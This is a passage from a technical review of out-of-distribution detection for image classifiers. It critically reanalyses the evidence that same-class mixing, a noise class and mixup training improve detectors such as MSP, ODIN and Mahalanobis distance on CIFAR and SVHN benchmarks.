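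Adding random noise is a poor way to make outliers of this kind. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) used a diffusion model that generates images from text, and added Gaussian noise to the numerical representation of a class name. The resulting images tended either to still show the class or to be far from it, and they were less effective in training than outliers from the paper's proposed method. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, 100,000 outliers from the proposed method gave a lower false positive rate than 300,000 real images (40.3% against 54.3%), but also a slightly lower AUROC (90.2 against 91.3). Hendrycks and colleagues had less success with an earlier generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained together with a CIFAR-10 classifier to produce outliers near the decision boundary. This raised the AUROC of MSP only from 88.1 to 89.6, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real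 outliers raised it to 97.2.

A noise class might still be worthwhile just for rejecting noise, which ordinary classifiers do not always do. In *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), MSP had an AUROC of 89.1 on uniform noise but a false positive rate of 99.6%. This can happen if nearly all noise images get about the same score and only 11% of ID images score lower. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then accepts nearly all the noise too.

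But there are other ways to reject noise. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, training on OpenImages outliers gave a nearly perfect AUROC on uniform noise without noise in training. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports almost complete separation of Gaussian noise from ID images after ordinary mixup without outliers. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector based on distances to the nearest training examples in feature space conclusively rejected noise images, but its rejection rates for other datasets varied.

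A comparison across many training methods would make it easier to judge whether a pure noise class improves detectors on real images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 training recipes and 21 post-hoc detectors, but the detectors use no OOD samples, and it does not test noise outliers or reject classes.

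## The original comparison with empirical risk minimisation

Ravikumar and colleagues compared ERM with VRM on handwritten digits and then on colour photographs. In the digit experiment both networks had a noise class, so only the mixing differed. In the photograph experiments the noise class apparently differed as well, which makes the results harder to interpret. They then trained their own detector with real outliers and compared it with published results for older detectors.

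Every network was trained with the same settings. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.01, which was divided by ten after 60% and again after 80% of the training. A tenth of the training images were used for validation, and the weights with the highest validation accuracy were kept, so the networks were selected for classification rather than out-of-distribution detection.

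### Handwritten digits

The digit experiment trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on MNIST. The VRM network trained on same-class mixtures and had a noise class. Ravikumar and colleagues gave the ERM network the same noise class to keep the comparison fair. The OOD inputs were images of uniform noise, and the detection score was maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| Training | Accuracy on digits | AUROC on uniform noise |
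|---|---|---|
| ERM, with noise class | 98.83% | 0.97 |
| VRM: same-class mixing, with noise class | 98.52% | 1.00 |

This comparison is the paper's only direct evidence about same-class mixing. The ERM network misranked about three in every hundred pairs of a digit and a noise image, and the VRM network almost none. The VRM network was slightly less accurate, misclassifying 148 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits compared with 117 for the ERM network. This difference is about two standard errors and may be due to chance.

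The comparison is weak evidence that mixing draws the decision boundary closer to the training data. Uniform noise looks nothing like a digit, and both networks had already trained on a similar kind of noise, so either could reject it with a very loose boundary. The ERM network's lower AUROC may not mean that it was worse at recognising noise, because under MSP, high confidence in the noise class may have counted towards accepting an image.

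### Three detectors on CIFAR

For the main comparison, Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using either ERM or VRM, then applied MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN to them. Each entry below gives the AUROC (×100) under ERM, then under VRM, with the change in brackets.

| Trained on | OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.21 → 90.30 (+0.09) | 98.67 → 97.94 (−0.73) | 97.19 → 93.46 (−3.73) |
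| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.73 → 89.82 (+1.09) | 97.97 → 99.07 (+1.10) | 92.68 → 93.91 (+1.23) |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.51 → 90.24 (+0.73) | 98.69 → 99.40 (+0.71) | 92.27 → 94.47 (+2.20) |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.79 → 74.24 (−1.55) | 98.13 → 96.82 (−1.31) | 89.34 → 74.64 (−14.70) |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 65.45 → 70.98 (+5.53) | 96.44 → 96.94 (+0.50) | 77.94 → 69.86 (−8.08) |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.90 → 73.94 (+7.04) | 97.89 → 98.35 (+0.46) | 80.20 → 73.70 (−6.50) |

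The mean changes are:

$$\text{MSP:}\quad \frac{0.09 + 1.09 + 0.73 - 1.55 + 5.53 + 7.04}{6} = \frac{12.93}{6} \approx +2.16$$

$$\text{Mahalanobis:}\quad \frac{-0.73 + 1.10 + 0.71 - 1.31 + 0.50 + 0.46}{6} = \frac{0.73}{6} \approx +0.12$$

$$\text{ODIN:}\quad \frac{-3.73 + 1.23 + 2.20 - 14.70 - 8.08 - 6.50}{6} = \frac{-29.58}{6} = -4.93$$

$$\text{All 18 comparisons:}\quad \frac{12.93 + 0.73 - 29.58}{18} = \frac{-15.92}{18} \approx -0.88$$

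VRM has the higher AUROC in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but its average AUROC is lower because its shortfalls are larger than its gains. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 11 or more wins would happen 24% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because they test the same network on three OOD datasets, so the count is even weaker evidence for VRM.

Five comparisons, all on CIFAR-100, changed by more than five points. Two were gains for MSP and three were losses for ODIN. The other 13 comparisons changed by an average of +0.06 points.

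Ravikumar and colleagues also report detection accuracy at the best threshold, again under ERM and then VRM:

| Trained on | OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.06 → 85.06 | 94.58 → 93.53 | 91.67 → 86.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 82.81 → 83.80 | 93.03 → 95.17 | 85.03 → 86.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 83.76 → 84.09 | 94.77 → 96.44 | 84.53 → 87.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 69.25 → 68.72 | 93.99 → 91.59 | 80.82 → 68.99 |
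| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 61.30 → 66.92 | 90.40 → 90.78 | 71.47 → 70.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 61.98 → 69.24 | 93.38 → 93.93 | 72.81 → 73.06 |
| Mean change | | +2.28 | +0.22 | −2.32 |

By this metric, VRM does better than ERM in 11 of the 18 comparisons, worse in 6 and the same in 1, with an average change of +0.06 points. ODIN loses less by this metric than by AUROC.

### The published claims

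Only some of the paper's claims match these numbers. For MSP, Ravikumar and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 1.29%, without showing how they calculated it. Their table gives 2.16 points, so they understate their best result.

With Mahalanobis distance, VRM is better than ERM in most cases and close to it where it is worse, as they claim. The gains on CIFAR-10 are larger than they look because the scores are near the maximum. VRM reduces the share of misranked pairs from 2.03% to 0.93% on TinyImageNet but increases it from 1.33% to 2.06% on SVHN.

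For ODIN they again say that VRM is better in most cases, but it is better in only two of six by AUROC and three of six by detection accuracy. They acknowledge that VRM harms ODIN on CIFAR-100 but say that all three detectors benefit on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the three OOD datasets, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rises by 0.64 points for MSP and 0.36 for Mahalanobis distance but falls by 0.10 for ODIN, whose detection accuracy falls by 0.40. ODIN gains on TinyImageNet and LSUN but loses slightly more on SVHN.

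After these tables, they conclude that VRM "may be better suited to train OoD detectors", but in the paper's conclusion they treat the hypothesis as proven. The tables support only the more cautious claim, and only for MSP and, more weakly, Mahalanobis distance.

### Losses on house numbers

The results depend heavily on the OOD dataset. On SVHN, VRM does worse than ERM in five of six comparisons, and AUROC falls by 3.7 points on average. On TinyImageNet and LSUN, VRM does better in ten of twelve, with average gains of 0.2 and 0.8 points. If a closer boundary around the ID data explained these gains, SVHN images should have become easier to reject too.

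The noise class could explain this pattern, because it trains a network to classify rough images as OOD. This might make TinyImageNet and LSUN images easier to detect, since shrinking them to fit a CIFAR network can leave jagged edges, and images of house numbers harder to detect, since they are smooth.

Same-class mixing could also explain the losses on SVHN. Mixtures have less contrast than real photographs, and the network learns to classify them with full confidence. It may then become more confident on other low-contrast images, which are common in SVHN. Ravikumar and colleagues tested neither explanation.

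### ODIN on CIFAR-100

ODIN normally improves on MSP, and it did in the ERM networks. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was higher than MSP's by 13.6 points on SVHN, 12.5 on TinyImageNet and 13.3 on LSUN. In the VRM networks the differences were +0.4, −1.1 and −0.2, so ODIN's extra backward pass gave almost no improvement.

The two negative values may reflect how ODIN was tuned. With a temperature of 1 and no perturbation, ODIN is identical to MSP, so tuning it for the best AUROC on each OOD dataset should never leave it below MSP, apart from sampling error. Ravikumar and colleagues don't say how they tuned ODIN. They may have kept settings that suited the ERM networks, or tuned it for a different metric. Either could exaggerate the harm from VRM, although the largest loss, 14.7 points on SVHN, would require very poor settings.

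The two metrics also show something odd about ODIN's ranking. On TinyImageNet, its AUROC under VRM is 69.86, lower than its detection accuracy of 70.37. To see what that implies, take the best threshold, and let $t$ be the share of ID images it accepts and $f$ the share of OOD images it accepts. Let $a$ be the probability that an ID image scores higher than an OOD image when the detector accepts both, and $b$ the same probability when it rejects both. Then

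$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + t f\, a + (1-t)(1-f)\, b$$

If the scores carried no information beyond which side of the threshold they fell on, $a$ and $b$ would both be one half, and the formula would reduce to $(t + 1 - f)/2$, which is the detection accuracy. An AUROC below the detection accuracy therefore means that $a$ or $b$ is below one half, so OOD images tend to score higher than ID images among the accepted images, the rejected images, or both.

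This could happen if ODIN, too, accepted images that the network confidently assigned to the noise class. Computing the score from the known classes alone would test this without retraining. Another possible explanation is that same-class mixing produces smaller gradients on ID images.

### Variation between ERM networks

Ravikumar and colleagues report one number for each comparison, without repeated runs or error bars. They appear to have trained one network for each combination of method, dataset and detector, twelve in all, or four if they reused the same networks for all three detectors.

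Some idea of how much such numbers can vary comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained the same architecture on the same datasets with ERM in 2018. Their MSP results on CIFAR-100 are higher than both of the 2020 results:

| OOD data | ERM, Lee and colleagues | ERM, Ravikumar and colleagues | VRM, Ravikumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5 | 75.79 | 74.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 65.45 | 70.98 |
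| LSUN | 75.8 | 66.90 | 73.94 |

The two ERM networks differ by up to 11.8 points, while the largest gain from VRM is 7.0 points. On average, VRM closes less than half the gap between the 2020 ERM network and the 2018 one. Across all three detectors and both training sets, the 2018 ERM results are higher than the 2020 VRM results in 15 of 18 comparisons.

This comparison does not isolate random variation, because the two groups may have used different training recipes and versions of the OOD images. It shows that other details can affect these scores more than the choice between ERM and VRM does. The large MSP gains on CIFAR-100 are also measured against an unusually weak baseline, and VRM might improve a stronger one less.

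Ravikumar and colleagues do not report how accurately the ResNet34 networks classified ID images, which would have shown whether the ERM networks were well trained. However, good accuracy would not guarantee good detection. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that newer versions of the pretrained networks in the torchvision library classify ID images better but detect OOD images much worse. They attribute part of this decline in detection to the augmentations used in training, a result that is also relevant to mixup between classes.

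### Two changes at once

Ravikumar and colleagues describe the ERM training of the ResNet34 networks as "standard training". For VRM, they report mixing examples within the same class and adding an extra class trained on Gaussian noise. They mention a noise class for the ERM network only in the digit experiment. Standard training normally has no such class, so the networks in the CIFAR comparison most likely differed in both the mixing and the noise class.

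There are four possible training methods. Write the AUROC that each would give as follows:

| | No noise class | Noise class |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | $A$ | $B$ |
| Same-class mixing | $C$ | $D$ |

The CIFAR experiments compared $D$ with $A$. That difference has three parts:

$$D - A = \underbrace{(C - A)}_{\text{mixing alone}} + \underbrace{(B - A)}_{\text{noise class alone}} + \underbrace{(D - B - C + A)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

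The interaction is the effect of the two changes together minus the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that $A$ is 70 and $D$ is 73. The published tables would look the same whether the noise class produced the whole gain ($B$ is 73 and $C$ is 70) or mixing did ($B$ is 70 and $C$ is 73).

The digit experiment compared $D$ with $B$, but its result cannot replace the missing CIFAR value because the experiment used a much smaller network and tested only on noise, which the noise class was designed to detect.

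If the ERM networks on CIFAR did have a noise class, the tables measure the effect of mixing alone. The results would then be worse for the hypothesis, because mixing would be responsible for ODIN's losses and for the results of five of the six comparisons on SVHN.

Calling both changes VRM also makes it unclear what the experiment tests, because a learner can add a noise class under ERM, as the digit experiment shows.

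### An experiment that would separate them

The obvious remedy is to train all four kinds of network, with several random starts for each. The average effect of mixing is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(C - A) + (D - B)\big]$$

and the effect of the noise class follows by exchanging $B$ and $C$.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the AUROC varies between them. If the AUROC has standard deviation $s$ across runs of the same kind, and there are $r$ runs of each kind, the standard error of the average effect of mixing is $s/\sqrt{r}$. With $s = 1$ point and $r = 5$, this is 0.45 points, so an effect the size of the MSP gain would be clear. An effect of 0.12 points, the mean change for Mahalanobis distance, would require about 280 runs of each kind to reach two standard errors. The interaction is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of the average effect, or 0.89 points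 in the example.

Other details should stay fixed. The experimenters should tune ODIN and Mahalanobis distance separately for each network in the same way, using data unrelated to the OOD test sets. They should compute MSP and ODIN from the known classes only, at least as a second score, and report classification accuracy along with detection. Testing on images that were all resized the same way would show whether roughness explains the difference between SVHN and the other datasets.

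Testing Ravikumar and colleagues' explanation would take more than detection scores. One could move outward from ID test images in fixed directions and record how far the network stays confident in the original class. If their hypothesis is right, this distance should be shorter after same-class mixing, and the networks with the shortest distances should give OOD images the lowest confidence.

### The full detector

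Ravikumar and colleagues' own detector extends the VRM networks in the comparison by adding a class that learns from real outliers blended with noise. They trained it with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

They compared its AUROC with results copied from Lee and colleagues for three older detectors. The third column shows whether their detector had been trained on outliers from the same dataset.

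| Trained on | OOD data | In training? | 2020 detector | Mahalanobis | ODIN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Yes | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Yes | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | No | 0.920 | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Yes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.939 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Yes | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.876 | 0.772 |
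| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | No | 0.716 | 0.982 | 0.856 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | Yes | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| SVHN | LSUN | No | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Average, all nine | | | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| Average, six in training | | | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.927 | 0.871 |
| Average, LSUN only | | | 0.874 | 0.993 | 0.897 | 0.866 |

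Over all nine rows, the detector comes second to Mahalanobis distance. It leads MSP by 0.085, although Ravikumar and colleagues report 0.076. They also swapped two MSP values when copying the last rows. The SVHN network actually scored 0.916 on LSUN and 0.929 on CIFAR-10. Correcting this lowers MSP's average on LSUN from 0.866 to 0.861 and leaves its overall average unchanged.

Ravikumar and colleagues say they copied the older detectors' numbers because the published ODIN scores on CIFAR-100 were higher than the ones they could obtain, so in this respect the copying favoured the older detectors. But the published scores come from a larger network, ResNet34, and a different training recipe, so the detection method alone does not explain the differences in the table.

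### Familiar and unfamiliar OOD data

On the six rows where the detector trained on outliers from the test dataset, it averages 0.995, slightly above Mahalanobis distance. On LSUN, the only dataset in the table that it never trained on, it averages 0.874, below ODIN and barely above MSP, which needs no outliers or retraining. The overall average of 0.954 combines those six rows with three LSUN rows, and would change if the benchmark contained a different proportion of each.

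Ravikumar and colleagues attribute much of their detector's lower average to CIFAR-100 against LSUN, where it scores 0.716. Without that row, its average is 0.984. But the row is hard to dismiss as an exception, because it is one of only three that test the detector on an unfamiliar dataset. Of those three, it is the hardest for both the detector and MSP, and MSP still does better on it.

ODIN and Mahalanobis distance had an advantage on LSUN as well, because Lee and colleagues tuned them on LSUN images. Their results with adversarial tuning make a fairer comparison with a detector that has never encountered LSUN:

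| Trained on | 2020 detector | Mahalanobis, adversarial tuning | ODIN, adversarial tuning | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.995 | 0.937 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.716 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| Average on LSUN | 0.874 | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.861 |

Mahalanobis distance loses about half its lead over the detector but remains well ahead, and ODIN is still slightly ahead on average. The SVHN network is the exception among the three, because its detector clearly beats ODIN and MSP on LSUN. Its training outliers were photographs of objects and animals. LSUN's photographs of rooms and buildings may be similar enough to these, and different enough from house numbers, for the extra class to generalise.

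The SVHN network's detection accuracy on CIFAR-100 also supports this. It was 96.3%, although CIFAR-100 was not among the training outliers, compared with 92.5% on CIFAR-10, which was. The two datasets have similar images of different classes. For a CIFAR network, however, both the ID images and LSUN are photographs, so learning that house numbers and TinyImageNet objects are OOD helps less in deciding whether LSUN's scenes are ID or OOD.

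Ravikumar and colleagues also tested all three networks on pure noise. The AUROC was at least 0.997 in every case except the CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise, where it was 0.918. The same network scored 0.997 on uniform noise. It had trained on outliers blended with Gaussian noise, so learning to reject photographs containing noise evidently did not guarantee that it would reject noise alone.

On CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the detector's AUROC of 71.6 is below its detection accuracy of 73.1, as ODIN's was under VRM, so on at least one side of the best threshold its ranking is worse than chance. Here the detector's score is the probability of the extra class itself, so including that class in a maximum cannot be the cause. Perhaps some CIFAR-100 photographs resemble the TinyImageNet outliers so closely that the network rejects them more confidently than it rejects LSUN scenes.

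### Classification accuracy

Ravikumar and colleagues report a classification accuracy of 44.95% on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with ERM for their mixup study reached 74.4%. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the accuracies are 91.9% and 94.4% respectively.

The training recipes differed. Zhang and colleagues used the full training set, an initial learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a variant of ResNet-18 that applies its operations in a different order. Ravikumar and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, a tenth fewer, though it seems unlikely that the smaller training set alone lowered accuracy by 29 points. They also do not mention cropping or mirroring the training images, and omitting this augmentation usually lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 considerably.

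The method may also have contributed. A network that learns to put TinyImageNet objects in the extra class may do the same with CIFAR-100 test images of similar objects, and each of those counts as a classification error. But the published label is "Baseline Acc", which could mean the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained for reference. In that case, the lost accuracy comes from the general recipe, and the detector's own accuracy is unknown.

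If 44.95% describes the detector's network, the low accuracy outweighs any benefit from detection in many settings. If, as before, one input in ten is OOD and all errors count equally, the network would misclassify 55.05% of the ID inputs even with perfect detection, for a total error rate of $0.9 \times 55.05\%$, or 49.5%. The ERM network from the mixup study, without any detector, would misclassify 25.6% of the ID inputs and accept every OOD input, for a total of $0.9 \times 25.6\% + 10\%$, or 33.0%. On CIFAR-10, the detector's network would have the lower total error, 7.3% against 15.0%, provided that its detection is perfect.

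A poorly trained classifier also makes the detection results harder to generalise. The features that separate the 100 known classes help a network recognise images that belong to none of them, and a network that misclassifies more than half of its test images has not learned those features well. Better training might raise the AUROC of 0.716 on LSUN, but the published numbers are not enough to estimate by how much.

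### Compute and memory

The detector's clearest advantage is its low compute and memory use. Ravikumar and colleagues measured compute by counting multiply-and-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a network, and compared each method with a classifier that has no detector. They measured memory with both a software estimate and actual usage on a graphics processor. Their detector added almost no compute or memory, while Mahalanobis distance required four times the compute of plain classification.

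The detector adds little computation because its score comes from the same forward pass as the class prediction. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and 512 features before its last layer, so an extra output adds only 512 weights and one constant. Mahalanobis distance needs a forward pass to find the nearest class, a backward pass to compute the perturbation, and another forward pass on the perturbed image. It then multiplies feature vectors by large covariance matrices. Lee and colleagues' full method repeats the perturbation for each layer it scores, so the total computation depends on the number of layers.

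The likelihood-ratio method, a third kind of rival, needed much more computation still. It compares the probabilities that two generative models assign to an image, and Ravikumar and colleagues note that it requires many forward passes through both.

These reductions matter on a phone or a small embedded processor, where a detector that quadruples the computation for each prediction may be impractical. Training takes more work, because it needs a set of outliers and teaches the network an extra class, but this happens only once.

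However, Mahalanobis distance can require less computation than that. Lee and colleagues tested a version that combines several layers but leaves out the perturbation, so it needs no backward pass. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 98.4, compared with 99.1 for the full method and 93.9 for the bare distance at a single layer. Most of the improvement therefore remains without the most computationally intensive step. This version still has to compute distances at each layer and needs examples to set the layer weights. The 2020 comparison of computation does not include it, although it would be a closer competitor than the full method.

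The detector's low overhead does not depend on VRM either. MSP adds no computation to an ordinary classifier, and Ravikumar and colleagues found that outlier exposure also has no significant overhead. Outlier exposure is the most natural baseline, since it trains on real outliers and computes its score in one forward pass, as their detector does. They compared its overhead with their detector's, but not its AUROC. Training both methods with the same network and outliers would show whether the extra class and the mixing improve detection at equal overhead.

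## Mixing examples of different classes

Ordinary mixup pairs images at random, so most mixed images combine two different classes. Their labels are mixed too, which trains the network to make less confident predictions. Researchers first recommended mixup for out-of-distribution detection because it reduces overconfidence, but most later tests found that it makes common detectors worse.

### Soft labels between classes

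As a vicinal distribution, cross-class mixup differs from same-class mixing in its labels, which move from one class to the other along with the image. Such soft labels put a limit on the logits. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output equals the label, so for a mixture of a dog and a truck with weight $\lambda$ on the dog, the ideal gap between their logits is

$$f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{truck}} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

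The ideal logit gap between the two classes is 0 for an even blend, 0.85 at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. With a hard label the ideal gap is infinite, so training keeps widening it. Mixup thus trains the network to lose confidence gradually as a dog image is blended with a truck image, whereas same-class mixing trains it to be fully confident on every mixture.

Mixing examples of different classes could help a detector if OOD inputs tend to fall between the known classes, where the network has been trained to make less confident predictions. But all the mixtures lie inside the convex hull of the training set, so the soft labels don't directly train the network to be less confident on inputs outside it.

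### Calibration and overconfidence

The early case for mixup rested on calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

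In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues measured this error in 2019 for several architectures on four small image datasets, ImageNet and three text datasets. Their results for an 18-layer ResNet were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
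| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

Mixup improved calibration only with a moderate $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error was much higher than with ERM because the network had become underconfident. With a suitable $\alpha$, networks did not drift towards overconfidence even after 1,000 epochs of training.

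Another experiment tested the effect of mixing images without mixing their labels. The researchers blended images as before but gave each blend the hard label of the closer image. The calibration benefit disappeared, so it had come from the soft labels.

They then tested detection with a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They trained it on STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and used Gaussian noise and ImageNet pictures of other classes as the OOD inputs. Mixup raised the AUROC from 73.3 to 95.9 on the noise and from 80.6 to 83.3 on the pictures. They concluded that mixup suits tasks in which uncertainty matters.

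These results come from one architecture and one training set, and one of the baselines looks odd. Temperature scaling, tuned for calibration, scored only 56.2 on the ImageNet pictures. It did not hurt detection like this in later tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, reports near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 88.1 with temperature scaling and 88.0 with plain MSP.

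The 2019 study also came close to testing whether vicinal training produces a tighter boundary around the training data. The researchers started from STL-10 images and moved away from them in random directions. The ERM network lost confidence and then quickly regained it, as the theorem by Hein and colleagues would suggest. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, along with its accuracy. Mixup therefore behaved better far from the data, but it didn't produce a tighter boundary, since an ERM network with temperature scaling lost confidence sooner.

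A well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at detecting OOD inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ID images and gives every ID image a confidence of exactly 95%. Its calibration error is zero. If it also gives every OOD input a confidence of 95%, MSP cannot separate the two groups, and its AUROC is 0.5.

### High entropy on familiar images

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested mixup more widely in *RegMixup* and contradicted the 2019 result. They trained a wide residual network and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five random starts. Their usual detection score was the entropy of the network's output, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. An output of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for truck has an entropy of 0.61.

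Detection requires low entropy on ID images and high entropy on OOD images. Pinto and colleagues argue that mixup raises entropy on both. A mixup network almost never trains on an unmixed image with a hard label, so it learns to make uncertain predictions on every input, including unmixed test images. To check this, they took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and blended each pair in 20 proportions. The ERM network had low entropy on nearly all the blends. The mixup network had higher entropy on almost all of them, even when one image made up nearly the whole blend.

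This can happen even when the labels are not very soft. Pinto and colleagues found that tuning mixup for accuracy usually leads to an $\alpha$ of about 0.2. At that setting, 58% of mixtures contain at least 95% of one image, and the dominant image has an average weight of 0.90. The average label is about as soft as under label smoothing, which typically moves a tenth of the probability to a uniform distribution.

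Their remedy, RegMixup, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds the mixup loss to it:

$$\ell = H\big(y_i;\, p(x_i)\big) + \eta\, H\big(\tilde{y}_i;\, p(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ are the mixed image and label, and $\eta$ is 1 in practice. Dividing this loss by $1 + \eta$ gives the vicinal risk for a distribution that puts half its probability on the training points and half on the mixtures. RegMixup therefore combines ERM and VRM equally.

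The added term also changes which mixtures work best. When the loss included clean images, tuning selected an $\alpha$ of 10 or 20, which makes most blends close to half and half. The network is trained on hard labels for clean images and very soft labels for plainly mixed ones, so it can tell them apart. Its entropy was low at both ends of the blending experiment and high in between.

The AUROCs (×100) for the wide residual network were:

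| Trained on | OOD data | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 |

With the six ResNet-50 comparisons included, mixup scored below ERM in 11 of 12 cases, by 3.3 points on average over all 12. RegMixup scored above ERM in all 12, by 2.7 points on average. Much of that average comes from SVHN with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the hardest near-OOD test, RegMixup gained about a point at most. (For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the published ERM and RegMixup scores are identical to two decimals for both architectures, which may be a copying error.)

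Mixup raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 97.0% but made it worse at OOD detection. The effects on ImageNet were small. On a set of deliberately difficult OOD images, the AUROC was 56.0 for ERM, 55.5 for mixup and 57.1 for RegMixup, all close to chance.

The 2022 evidence is stronger than the 2019 evidence because it covers more training sets and repeated runs. Both results may still be right. The ERM network in the 2019 study was poor at rejecting noise, so mixup had a lot of room to improve on it. STL-10 also has only 5,000 labelled training images, so ERM may have overfitted more there than on CIFAR.

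### The diagnosis of pretrained networks

Many detection papers start from the pretrained ImageNet networks in the torchvision library. Xiong and colleagues investigated why the second version of these networks detects OOD inputs worse than the first. For ResNet-50, the new weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%. The researchers compared the two versions with four detectors:

- The maximum logit score (MLS) uses the largest raw logit, without the softmax.
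- ASH removes many of the weaker activations in a late layer, rescales the rest and computes a score from the resulting logits.
- NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images.
- KNN uses only the distance in feature space to the $k$-th nearest training image.

Their AUROCs, averaged over near and far OOD data, were:

| Detector | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2, last layer retrained |
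|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The detectors that depend on logits lost between 10 and 30 points, and ASH fell to near chance. KNN, which does not use the logits, lost less than one point.

The second version's training recipe differs from the first's in many ways, so Xiong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and added one ingredient at a time. Random erasing blanks out part of the image, and TrivialAugment alters the image at random, for example by changing its brightness. Both leave the label unchanged. Label smoothing changes only the label, and mixup changes both the image and the label. The other ingredients were longer training, a different weight decay and averaging the weights over time.

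With MLS as the score, only label smoothing and mixup made detection much worse. Mixup lowered the AUROC from 87.0 to 84.0 and raised the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate from 46.9% to 57.8%, although accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. With KNN, no ingredient changed the AUROC by more than about a point.

### How the logits come to overlap

Soft labels affect the logits through the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to logit $j$ is

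$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_j} = p_j - y_j$$

With a hard label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the right class's logit is always negative, so every training step pushes that logit up. With label smoothing of strength 0.1 and ten classes, the target for the right class is 0.91. At a confidence of 0.95, the gradient is then +0.04 instead of −0.05, so training pushes the logit down. Xiong and colleagues prove that label smoothing and mixup both weaken the upward push on the largest logit in this way.

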